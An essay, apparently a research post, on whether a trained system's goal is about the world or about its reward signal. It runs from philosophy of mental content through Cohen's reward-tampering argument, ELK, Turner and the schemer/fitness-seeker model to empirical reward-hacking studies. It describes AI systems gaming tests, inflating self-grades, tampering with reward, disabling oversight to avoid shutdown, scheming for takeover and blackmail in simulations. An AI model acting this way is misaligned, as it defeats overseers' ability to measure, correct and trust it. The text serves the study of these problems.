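Neander's condition about means and ends gives a similar result. The robot responds to the level *by* responding to the reading, which favours the level as what its perception is about, but when it acts, it changes the reading *by* changing the level, so filling the tank is the means and the reading is the end. Taken a step further, the same reasoning makes the reading a means to reward.

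This doesn't show that training selected for the reading alone. The level also affected reward, because it moved the gauge, whereas the thumping of the heart had no effect on survival. The level and the reading both caused the robot's success, and philosophers of biology have met the same ambiguity. In one of Neander's examples, a change in an antelope's haemoglobin let it take up more oxygen, and so climb higher and reach richer pasture. Selection favoured every step, so the function of the change seems to include all of them.

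One reply is to count the farmer's choices as part of the selection process. The farmer bought this gauge because it follows the water, and would have thrown out a robot that left the crops dry. Shea allows that a designer's purpose, as well as a history of feedback, can give a system its functions. On this view, the robot's goal is about the tank because the farmer set everything up to keep the tank full. Fodor had objected to a similar move for natural minds. If a student's concept means "dog" and not "dog or fox" only because the teacher intended it to, then the theory explains one mind's content by appealing to another's. The objection matters less for a machine, which does have a designer. The remaining problem is that content would then describe what the robot is for and no longer predict what it does. A robot could "want" a full tank in this sense and still jam the gauge as soon as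 it could, just as a faulty heart is supposed to pump even when it doesn't.

A more useful reply is that the robot's goal takes its content from whichever variable in its world-model the robot uses to rank its options. Papineau needed the same idea for the buried iPhone. Suppose the world-model has one variable for the level and another for the reading. The first is about the level because it helps the robot predict many things, including the sound of the overflow pipe, the weight of the tank and how long the irrigation will last. The second predicts where a needle will point. Which of them the robot uses to rank its options is a fact about its inner workings, which reward from a working gauge may not settle. This reply also helps with the worry that the world-model was learned entirely from instruments, because a variable that helps predict a dozen different instruments isn't tied to any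 one of them.

### A robot with no history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a perfect physical copy of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But on standard versions of teleosemantics, Swampman has no beliefs or desires, because nothing in him was selected for anything.

Some defenders accept this. Dretske compares Swampman to a copy of his old car that a storm assembles in a junkyard. A needle on the copy's dashboard doesn't move when someone adds fuel, but it isn't broken, because nobody made it to measure fuel. Others, including Papineau, say that teleosemantics describes what beliefs and desires are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature doesn't refute it.

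A less exotic case matters more for robots. Suppose one farmer trains a robot by reading the gauge, another trains one by lifting the lid, and the two robots end up with identical settings. On theories that rely on history, the robots can have different goals, even though they will do exactly the same thing in the same situation, such as when someone opens the panel.

### Interpretation, and Lewis on natural properties

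According to *interpretationism*, an agent's beliefs and desires are the ones that would make the best sense of its behaviour. Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed this view in different ways. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading of the kimu on similar grounds, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But on that reading, the kimu's behaviour around the flag makes no sense unless we add that they can't tell when snorf are near.

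While the panel is locked, "it wants a full tank" and "it wants a 'full' reading" explain everything the robot has done equally well. An interpreter can also consider what the robot would do in other circumstances. If it would leave an open panel alone and pump, it wants a full tank or something that gives the same choice. If it would jam the gauge, it wants the reading. Once we know this, interpretationism gives a clear answer, but that answer is based on predictions of the robot's behavior, so we can't use it to make those predictions.

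A comment under *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a post about reading the contents of neural networks, suggests a test that requires no tampering. To find out whether someone has correctly identified a horse by their own standards, we can check what they then expect, such as how it will react to a carrot. Similarly, if the robot expects water to run from the tap whenever *F* is on, then *F* is probably about the water. But this would show only what the robot believes, and a robot that wants the reading may also have accurate beliefs about the water.

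Behaviour always fits many interpretations, including absurd ones. Lewis argued, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), that which interpretation is best depends partly on what the world is like. Some properties are more *natural* than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Being green is more natural than being green until 2030 and blue afterwards. When two interpretations fit equally well, the one that assigns more natural contents is better. In a related move, Robert Rupert restricts his causal theory to natural kinds. He thought he needed this restriction to block the disjunction problem, but Adams and Aizawa (2021), in *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, doubt that he needs it given his other assumptions.

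Suppose the panel opens and the robot jams the gauge. Lewis's proposal explains why the simpler interpretation, that the robot wanted a "full" reading all along, is better than the interpretation that it wanted a full tank until that morning and a "full" reading afterwards. But we can't use naturalness to choose between the level and the reading before the panel opens, because the height of some water and the position of a needle are both ordinary physical quantities, and the number 1 in a computer's memory is hardly stranger. Naturalness therefore helps rule out patched-together contents but does little to solve the distality problem. Natural latents are a later attempt to make a similar idea exact.

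### Applying the theories to language models

Demski's short post *Teleosemantics!* brought teleosemantics to AI alignment in 2023. He defines the meaning of a symbol as whatever the symbol has been optimised to reflect accurately. A map of a town is about the town because someone adjusted it until it matched. The definition suits beliefs. It explains why a robot that corrupts its own estimate of the water level no longer has an estimate of that level, because nothing is now adjusting the estimate to match the water. It doesn't apply directly to goals, because a goal isn't supposed to reflect anything accurately. To extend it to them, one would have to say that a goal inherits its content from the beliefs it uses, as in the reply about variables.

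A follow-up post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, describes a version of the theory in which Swampman's thoughts have meaning. In this version, the best explanation of those thoughts is that they are optimised to match the world, just as the best explanation of a grandmaster's moves is the desire to win. Meaning then no longer depends on history, and the theory moves much closer to interpretationism, because the test is now what best explains the system.

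Language models raise a more basic doubt about whether anything inside a system that learned from text is about the world at all. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), after the *vectors*, or lists of numbers, that such models use to represent words. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises their argument, they distinguish five ways of connecting a representation to something and consider reference to things in the world the most important. They argue that some models achieve this reference through causal and historical relations to those things, and that training on human feedback strengthens the connection, though some models may achieve it without such training in limited domains. They don't claim that the models understand anything.

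If people reward true answers when they give a model feedback, training selects states that track the facts, but people reward the answers they believe are true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a further step, in which developers train a separate *reward model* on human ratings and use its output in place of people's ratings. The causal chain then runs from the fact to the reviewer's belief, the rating, the reward model's score and finally the change in the language model. Mollo and Millière's argument gives a reason to think that such a system can represent the fact, but not that its goal is about the fact rather than a later link in the chain.

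Work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about which theories could apply to AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that store plans and beliefs as English sentences and use a language model to act on them. On Fodor's view, having beliefs and desires means having inner sentences that play the right part in producing behaviour, and these agents have sentences we can read. They also qualify if desires are dispositions to act, but might not if desires require an inner organisation like a human's. Still, a stored sentence such as "keep the tank full" doesn't settle what the agent wants. The English words are about the tank by convention, and an agent could store them while choosing its actions by the gauge.

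*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that theories tied to biological evolution will be hard to apply to language models, and favours Shea's account because it accepts other kinds of history. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) finds that teleosemantics in general can't explain how a system first comes to use its states in an organised way, because it explains the content of states only in systems that already do. For the robot, this means that *F* has no content early in training, before a pump controller relies on it. It might matter whether the first controller relied on the reading or on an estimate of the level.

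David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), notes that many theories explain a state's content by what it carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. He says that the relevant information might be what the state correlated with during training, and that nobody has anything close to a complete theory. During the robot's training, *F* correlated with both the level and the reading, so which of them *F* is about would have to depend on how the robot uses it.

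Some philosophers are more pessimistic. Stich doubted early on that Dretske's notions of indication and function could yield contents as definite as people usually suppose beliefs to have. In the discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says the same of informational and teleological theories in general. Others can accept that a frog's states lack definite contents, as long as human beliefs and desires have them. A trained robot may be more like a frog than a person in this respect.

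### Verdicts, and when they matter

The table gives each theory's verdict on the robot that the farmer trained for a year with one gauge behind a locked panel.

| Theory | What fixes the content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever switches *F* on | Either, along with every other cause |
| Dretske, strict information | What *F* guarantees | The reading |
| Dretske, with learning | What an open-ended set of signs has in common | The level only if the robot can keep learning new signs |
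| Fodor | The cause on which the others depend | The reading |
| Millikan | What *F* had to match for its users to succeed | The reading if reward defines success, the level if the farmer's purpose does |
| Neander | What training favoured responding to, with ends before means | The level if responding to it helped to earn the robot's success, otherwise the reading |
| Papineau | The effect for which selection favoured the desire | Undecided; perhaps the level on his later version |
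| Schroeder | The representation that drives learning | Depends on what the gauge's output represents |
| Interpretationism | What makes best sense of actual and possible behaviour | Undecided until one knows what the robot would do with the panel open |
| Lewis on naturalness | Among equally good interpretations, the more natural | No preference between the level and the reading |
| Content from the world-model | The variable that the robot uses to rank its options | Depends on the robot's inner workings |

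The theories that most strongly imply that the robot's goal is about the gauge reading have trouble explaining how thoughts in general can be about distant things. Fodor's theory, for example, also implies that someone who could recognise dogs by only one look was thinking about the look. These implications are therefore weak evidence that the robot in particular has a goal about its gauge. The worry about what the score selected is more serious, because it arises for the robot and not for the frog.

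"Either" can mean two things. The robot might have a definite goal that a full tank or a "full" reading would satisfy. Pumping achieves at least one of these with probability 0.9 + 0.005 = 0.905, and jamming achieves one for certain, so a robot with this goal jams the gauge. Or there might be no fact about which of the two it wants. Then we can't predict from its goal what it will do when the panel opens, and its action may depend on details of its settings that we wouldn't call a goal.

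A judgment of what the robot's goal is about changes a prediction only if it depends on something that also affects what the robot does. The variable the robot uses to rank its options meets this condition, but the farmer's purpose can make the goal "about" the tank without changing any number inside the robot. Training history is an intermediate case because it is evidence about the settings it produced, but two robots with the same settings will behave alike whatever their histories.

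Where a verdict does bear on behaviour, the difference can show before anyone unlocks the panel. Suppose the robot has learned to use two more instruments, each right 95% of the time and with errors independent of the gauge's. After pumping, the gauge reads "full" and both of the others disagree. The probability of a full tank is now

(0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05²) / (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.32

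A robot whose goal uses the level variable pumps again, while one whose goal uses the original gauge's reading stops because that reading already meets its goal.

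## Why training data may not separate the two goals

When the panel opens, the farmer's robot's behavior depends on whether it ranks its options by the water or by the gauge. The training data cannot favor the water, because a goal about a signal always fits the data at least as well as a goal about what the signal measures, and mistakes in the signal can make it fit better. Researchers disagree much more about whether a system acquires the goal that fits best.

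### An agent that infers its goal from reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider an agent that treats each reward as information about what it is supposed to achieve. They argue that such an agent will try to take control of the reward if it is capable enough.

Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. The designers want an AI to raise this number, so they point a camera at the box, run a program that reads the digits in the image, and give the result to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. On the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on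 the box. On the *proximal* model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both models match every reward so far because nothing has ever come between the camera and the box. Cohen takes the terms from the distality problem in philosophy.

Getting from there to a bad outcome takes six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
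2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It has no large *inductive bias* against the proximal model. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some hypotheses over others before it sees any evidence.
4. It can tell the two models apart with a cheap experiment.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
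6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The agent might experiment by holding a sheet of paper with "0.9" written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The reward comes through the camera, so the agent receives 0.9 and drops the distal model. From then on, its goal is to have a high number in front of the camera. People would switch off an agent they caught doing this, so Cohen thinks the best long-term plan for high reward is to make sure nobody can interfere. The assumptions about control and contests are meant to establish that such a plan would work.

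The designers can't make the experiment come out the other way. One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent a few sheets of paper during training and marking those rewards as ones that don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need a signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". This is slightly more complicated, but it still fits every reward the agent receives. Designers can correct the agent only by sending it a signal, and a hypothesis about the signals they send will account for the correction too.

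### How much bias would be enough

Whether the agent has a large enough bias against the proximal model depends on its surroundings. Cohen thinks a chess program would have one. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a short description of that program's world, while the proximal model has to describe a planet and a computer on it that simulates chess and records who won. It is also hard to see how the program could test between the two models by moving pawns. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs very little extra description to state the proximal model.

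A rough calculation shows how large the bias would have to be. Suppose that the proximal model takes *k* more bits to describe than the distal one, and that each extra bit halves its initial odds. For large *k*, the agent then gives it a probability *p* of about 2⁻ᵏ. If the proximal model is true, controlling the camera would add *g* to the reward at each of the *T* steps that remain. An experiment that costs *c* is worth running if

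*p* × *g* × *T* > *c*

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, so *g* is 0.4, and running the experiment loses the agent one unit of reward. With 10,000 steps to go, the agent should run the experiment if *p* is above 1/4,000, so a bias of 12 bits is just enough to stop it. With a million steps to go, stopping it takes a bias of 19 bits. With five steps to go, the agent should run the experiment only if it already thinks the proximal model is more likely than not.

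The conclusion therefore doesn't apply to an agent designed to care only about the near future, though such an agent is less useful for long projects. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. He thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that satisfy this assumption unless someone deliberately builds one that doesn't.

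### Labels on bridges

Demski had earlier found a similar problem in learning from labelled examples. The better of the two systems in *Stable Pointers to Value II* checks for a bridge in its model of the physical situation instead of in camera images. If it still counts a video of a bridge as a bridge, the designers can show it a screen playing the video and label that example "no bridge".

Demski then points out a flaw in the improved system that more examples can't fix. The system might conclude that a situation counts as a bridge if it appeared in this system's training set and a person labelled it "bridge". This test refers to particular acts of labelling during training, which are physical events like any other. It is narrower than the test of whether people *would* label the situation a bridge. The table compares three tests on three training examples, including one that the person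 labelled incorrectly.

| Training example | Looks like a bridge on camera | Is a bridge | A person labelled it "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A screen showing a bridge | Yes | No | No |
| A bridge that the person missed in fog | No | Yes | No |

The screen example is evidence against the camera test, and the fog example is evidence against the test the designers wanted. No example could be evidence against the test in the last column, because the designers would need one with both labels at once.

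Demski tentatively proposes having people give feedback on the hypotheses themselves. They might classify examples from imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge, so the narrow test gives the wrong answer there. He isn't sure how this should work in detail, and it requires the system to explain what it has learned in terms people can follow, which is also a hard problem.

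But the person's answer about an imaginary world is also a label, so the system could replace the narrow test with the broader one, on which a bridge is whatever a person calls a bridge when asked. A commenter on the post writes that if the system's category is "things that cause people to include them in the category", then it contains images designed to overwhelm the judgment of anyone who looks at them. Demski replies that he shares the intuition that people should be able to tell the system what mistake it is making, but he thinks any real fix has to change how the system gets its feedback.

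### What mistakes in the labels are worth

If every label is correct, "is a bridge" and "a person labelled it 'bridge'" predict the labels equally well, and only the learner's inductive bias can choose between them. Wrong labels can break the tie. Suppose that people label 1,000 examples and get 20 of them wrong. A learner that treats the mistakes as random noise gives each correct label a probability of 0.98 and each wrong one a probability of 0.02. One can measure how badly it predicts the labels by adding up −log₂ of these probabilities, which gives a cost in bits:

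980 × 0.0291 + 20 × 5.644 = 28.6 + 112.9 ≈ 141 bits

A hypothesis that predicts every label with certainty, including the mistakes, has a log loss of zero bits. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour, so a 141-bit difference multiplies them by more than 10⁴². The biases of 12 and 19 bits in the previous calculation would have no practical effect.

But a hypothesis about labels can gain at most 141 bits, and it gains nothing if it can't predict which labels are wrong. "People labelled it, and people are wrong 2% of the time" gives every label the same probability as the noise hypothesis does, and takes the same number of bits. The learner could instead memorise the mistakes, but specifying which 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 138 bits. That uses up almost the whole gain, and the list wouldn't help with the next example.

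The gain is real when the mistakes follow a pattern. If all 20 mistakes occur among 100 examples recorded in fog, a hypothesis that people are wrong a fifth of the time in fog, and never otherwise, needs 72 bits to encode them. It gains 69 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the effect of fog. If people always mislabel one unusual design of bridge, a short rule predicts every mistake and gains nearly all of the 141 bits.

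When labellers' mistakes follow a pattern, training rewards a system for modelling the labellers, but a system can do that without having their labels as its goal. "It is a bridge, but people miss bridges in fog" predicts the labels as well as "people label it a bridge", provided both include the same account of what people see in fog. The difference is whether the system's goal is about the bridge or the label. In principle, a designer could build a system that keeps its beliefs about labelling separate from its goal about bridges. But training scores an ordinary classifier only on the label it outputs, so its whole task is to predict labels.

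The farmer's robot is in a worse position than this suggests. It can't predict the gauge's mistakes, but it doesn't need to, because it sees the reading and the reward always follows the reading. Suppose it can also tell from the overflow pipe whether the tank is really full. Over 1,000 rounds of pumping, the level and the reading disagree about 50 times. Encoding the rewards then takes 286 bits under the hypothesis that reward follows the level with 5% noise, but none under the hypothesis that it follows the reading.

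### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

The same two hypotheses appear when designers try to get honest answers from a trained system. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the AI carried out a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI chooses a plan whose video they would like.

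A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera, so that the video looks fine. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the theft and the photograph. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. At least two different reporters would answer every question correctly in those cases.

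The *direct translator* finds out what the predictor believes and puts it in terms people understand. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is in the vault or in a thief's bag. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. An AI that chose its plans by the simulator's answers would have a reason to fool the camera, since a convincing video would be enough to get the answer that the diamond is safe.

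If people get any of the training answers wrong, the simulator fits the data better than the translator, because it makes the same mistakes they do. A hypothesis about labels gains the most in this case, since the simulator models how people arrive at their answers. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside and assume that people make no mistakes, so that both reporters fit the data equally well.

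"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't claim that training would produce the simulator, and says it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. It proposes a way of training the reporter and then looks for any conceivable case in which that method fails, however unlikely. For the vault, it assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with tidy networks of causes and effects, an admitted simplification. It also accepts that more cameras might solve the problem in practice, but it seeks a solution that doesn't depend on having more sensors than the AI can fool.

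In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then ran a prize competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to some of the ideas. One idea was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the predictor, since the simulator's answers depend only on the video. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would vary without being any more informative about the diamond. EleutherAI, a research group, took up the problem a few years after the original report, and its introduction, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still says there is no surefire way to find out what a trained model believes.

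### Turner's objection

Cohen's agent treats rewards as evidence about its goal. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that rewards don't play this role in most of the systems people train, so one can't assume that those systems will come to want reward. His argument concerns *policy-gradient* learning, a common family of training methods. The network's internal settings θ determine the probability π(*a* | *s*) that it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After an action that earns a reward *R*, the simplest of these methods changes the settings by

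Δθ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely fastest, and α is a small number that scales the step. The reward *R* determines how far the settings move, but the network doesn't have to receive *R* as an input or contain a representation of it.

In Turner's example, a robot puts rubbish in a bin and a person then presses a button to give it reward. While the robot works, its network tracks the rubbish, the bin and its own arm, and the reward strengthens the computations that led to the action. A thought like "this will get me reward" is strengthened only if the robot already had it and it helped produce the action. Turner asks why anyone should expect the robot to come to want reward in particular. If training takes place in a room with blue walls, blue walls accompany every success, but nobody predicts that the robot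 will come to want blue walls.

A capable robot will eventually find out what the button does, but Turner argues that by then its goal will already be to put the rubbish in the bin. It can predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it and lead it to neglect the rubbish, so its current goal gives it a reason not to press the button, just as Hibbard's goals give him a reason to avoid methamphetamine.

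Turner also rejects two general reasons for expecting the opposite. One is a set of theorems showing that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the behaviour that earns the most reward. One condition is that the learner explores so thoroughly that it can't miss a large reward anywhere. A robot that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so no sensible designer would let it explore that thoroughly.

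Turner disputes the other argument, which is that training selects for high reward and so should produce systems that want it. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced animals that want to pass on their genes, but it produced animals that want food and sex. When two things always occur together, selecting for one also selects for the other. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a target, and the target is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the target and reaching red things.

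He claims that ordinary training won't make reward a system's main goal, which is a narrower claim than his critics sometimes attribute to him. He accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and that an idealised agent will maximise reward if its designer defines it as a reward-maximiser. He also holds that a reward function doesn't describe what the designers want, and that they should choose rewards for the habits of thought those rewards will build.

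None of this shows that the trained system will have the goal its designers intended. The robot with the bin might want the rubbish in the bin, or just out of sight. While the panel is locked, the computations that lead the farmer's robot to pump may refer to the level, the reading, or neither in particular. Turner's argument weakens the case for expecting a goal about reward, but it doesn't help us tell which of the other links in the chain the goal is about.

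### Learning new tasks and exploiting imperfect rewards

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to find out what earns reward and spend the rest getting it. Habits from earlier games will help it guess, but it can't rely on them completely. An agent that succeeds has to represent reward and deliberately try to increase it.

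Turner's defenders answer that an agent can do all this without wanting reward for its own sake. People who play a new game also watch the score to learn what they are supposed to do, and many would refuse to change it by editing the game's files. One critic of Cohen's argument describes a monk who realises that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but declines it because he knows it would turn his goals towards the drug and away from what he cares about now, such as seeing other people smile. Cohen thinks the deeper motive makes no difference as long as the agent pursues whatever earns reward. But the motive matters once the agent can cheat, because an agent that uses the score only to learn the rules will stop following it when it no longer reflects the game, unlike one that simply wants a high score. Cohen's example shows that capable agents will represent reward, but not that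 they will want it for its own sake.

Another reply, from the discussion under Turner's essay, is that the reward almost never matches the task perfectly. Wherever the two differ, behaviour that aims at reward earns more than behaviour that aims at the task, and training will gradually favour it. With the robot that can hear the overflow pipe, for example, the tank is full but the gauge fails to show it in about 45 of every 1,000 rounds of pumping. A robot that wants a full tank hears the overflow, stops pumping and gets no reward. A robot that wants a "full" reading pumps again and will probably get one, if the gauge's errors are independent from round to round. Each of these cases strengthens behaviour that aims at the reading. The same cases gave the hypothesis about the reading its advantage of 286 bits.

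The effect of mismatches between the reward and the task may depend on when they occur in training. If the early rewards match the task closely, a robot may come to want the task, the reward, or some of each. If it comes to want the task and understands its own training by the time mismatches appear, it could try to protect its goal, for example by avoiding situations where training would change it. A robot that meets many mismatches earlier, while it is still too simple to do this, can't protect its goal. No argument on either side settles which will happen in general, and the answer probably differs between training processes.

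Turner gave up part of his case in his 2025 essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had argued that reward-seeking thoughts would be missing early in training, when a system's main goals form, because the system wouldn't yet know what reward is. He now says he overlooked that language models read enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they start it with a concept of reward that training can strengthen. They may also pick up from that text the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and then live up to it. He considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. A commenter on the essay agrees that the evidence so far counts against pure reward-maximisers, but sees signs that training could make sufficiently capable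 systems care, at least in part, about whatever gets them selected.

### Three kinds of motivation that fit equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to describe these possibilities without deciding between them in advance. The model applies to *cognitive patterns*, the parts of a system's thinking that influence its actions. In its causal graph, a pattern leads to actions, the actions to results, and the results to reward. Reward then affects whether the pattern still has influence in deployment. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes during training lead to its having influence in deployment.

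Three kinds of motivation can be equally fit. A *fitness-seeker* wants to keep its influence, or wants something just before influence in the graph, such as reward. A *schemer* wants something else entirely and keeps its influence in order to get it. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower wants, each for something that happened to correlate with success in training. The table shows what each would look like in the farmer's robot.

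| Motivation | What the robot might want | Why it pumps in training | What it might do once the panel is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | A high reward | Pumping is the only way to get one | Jam the gauge |
| Schemer | Control of the farm's water supply | The farmer keeps robots that pump | Go on pumping until it can take over the supply |
| Kludge | A running pump, a moving needle and the sound of the overflow | Pumping produces all three | Probably go on pumping |

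If there is only one best way to behave in training, all three behave that way. If the gauge is perfect, a robot that simply wants a full tank is just as fit. With the farmer's gauge, it is slightly less fit because it stops pumping in the 45 rounds where it hears the overflow and the gauge is wrong. The kludge in the table has the same weakness, and training would have to adjust what it wants to match the gauge's mistakes too.

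Something outside the graph has to determine which of several equally fit motivations a system ends up with. It could be the concepts the system brings from its reading, or how easy each motivation is to learn. In a later clarification, Mallen adds that much of human motivation comes from culture, so selection among our ancestors doesn't explain it. He expects something similar in AI systems once they can remember, communicate and influence their own training, which would let their motivations keep changing after deployment.

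The model also implies that exploiting a badly written test is not enough to identify a system's goal. If the exploit earns reward in training, a fitness-seeker would use it to get the reward, a schemer would use it to stay in service, and a kludge would use it because passing tests is one of the things it has come to want.

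## What trained language models reveal about the goal they learned

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one in training. The reward had correctly specified the intended goal. Running past the coin earned nothing, so if the agent wanted reward, it was wrong about where reward came from.

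Langosco and colleagues could tell the two goals apart by moving the coin. Separating a language model's task from its grader is harder, because any test needs a way to score the model, and a capable model may work out how it is being scored. Whether the model cheats is a more visible sign of which goal it learned.

### Why cheating is weak evidence

Language models that write programs sometimes rewrite the tests that check their code, or make the code return the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It may be a deliberate attempt to tamper with the measurement, but it can also be a habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. It could do this every time without representing a grader.

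One way to test whether cheating is only a habit is to see whether it spreads to unfamiliar tasks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, for cheating on programming tasks. On new tasks similar to those in training, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on a different set of programming tasks, and on writing tasks such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". The model already cheated often on the writing tasks, which left less room for a rise, but the weak transfer between the two sets of programming tasks suggests a fairly narrow habit.

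Models that cheat equally often can also differ in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The model learned to cheat whether or not the prompt described cheating as acceptable. When the prompt didn't, the model also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated office scenarios. The model trained with the description scored about as well on those scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat.

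How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. The Center for AI Safety hid files containing ready-made answers in a range of tasks, without forbidding models to use them. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks and 100% of the tasks that involved writing reports or answering knowledge questions, according to a Ukrainian news report, Channel 24's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. On its own tests, the security company Gray Swan found cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. These rates can help someone choose a model, but they don't identify the goal behind the cheating.

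Models that reason in words before they act sometimes write that they are trying to fool the grader. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows that models can behave similarly while giving different reasons. It rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Some of the models had first learned a written code of conduct that forbade this. By the end of training, these models gave harmful answers about as often as the model that had never learned the code. But they argued that the rules did not apply in 92% of cases before giving a harmful answer, compared with 34% for the other model.

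Unlike a model acting out of habit, a model whose goal is the grader's verdict should switch to doing something else if it comes to think that the grader rewards that instead.

### A model that grades its own work

The experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a model direct control over its own reward. It used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Training had three versions:

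- In the control version, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was.
- In the "honest" version, the model also gave its answer a grade from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" version, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and selfgrade versions used the same prompts, so a difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

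On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade version rose to about 0.95, while the quality of its answers was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. The quality measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so even a decent summary can score well below 1. The models' grades for their summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added about 0.37. Inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where it is clearer whether an answer is right. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can learn to do the task and inflate its grades at the same time.

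This is a clear case of training that favours the signal over what it stands for. It is weaker evidence that the models had high grades as their goal. Writing a high number always earned a high reward, so a model could learn to write that number without representing what it was for, as Turner argued about reward in general. The experiment did not test whether the models would switch to low grades after learning that low grades now earned a high reward.

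### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research built their July 2026 study around a test of this kind. They call a model a *reward-seeker* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can be a reward-seeker on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

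The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might not believe the statement, or might recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the user because it expected graders to reward that.

They therefore change the model's beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*. They train it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if some claim were true. Afterwards the model tends to answer questions and act as if the claim were true, which is all "belief" means here. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so that the model can't simply copy that behaviour.

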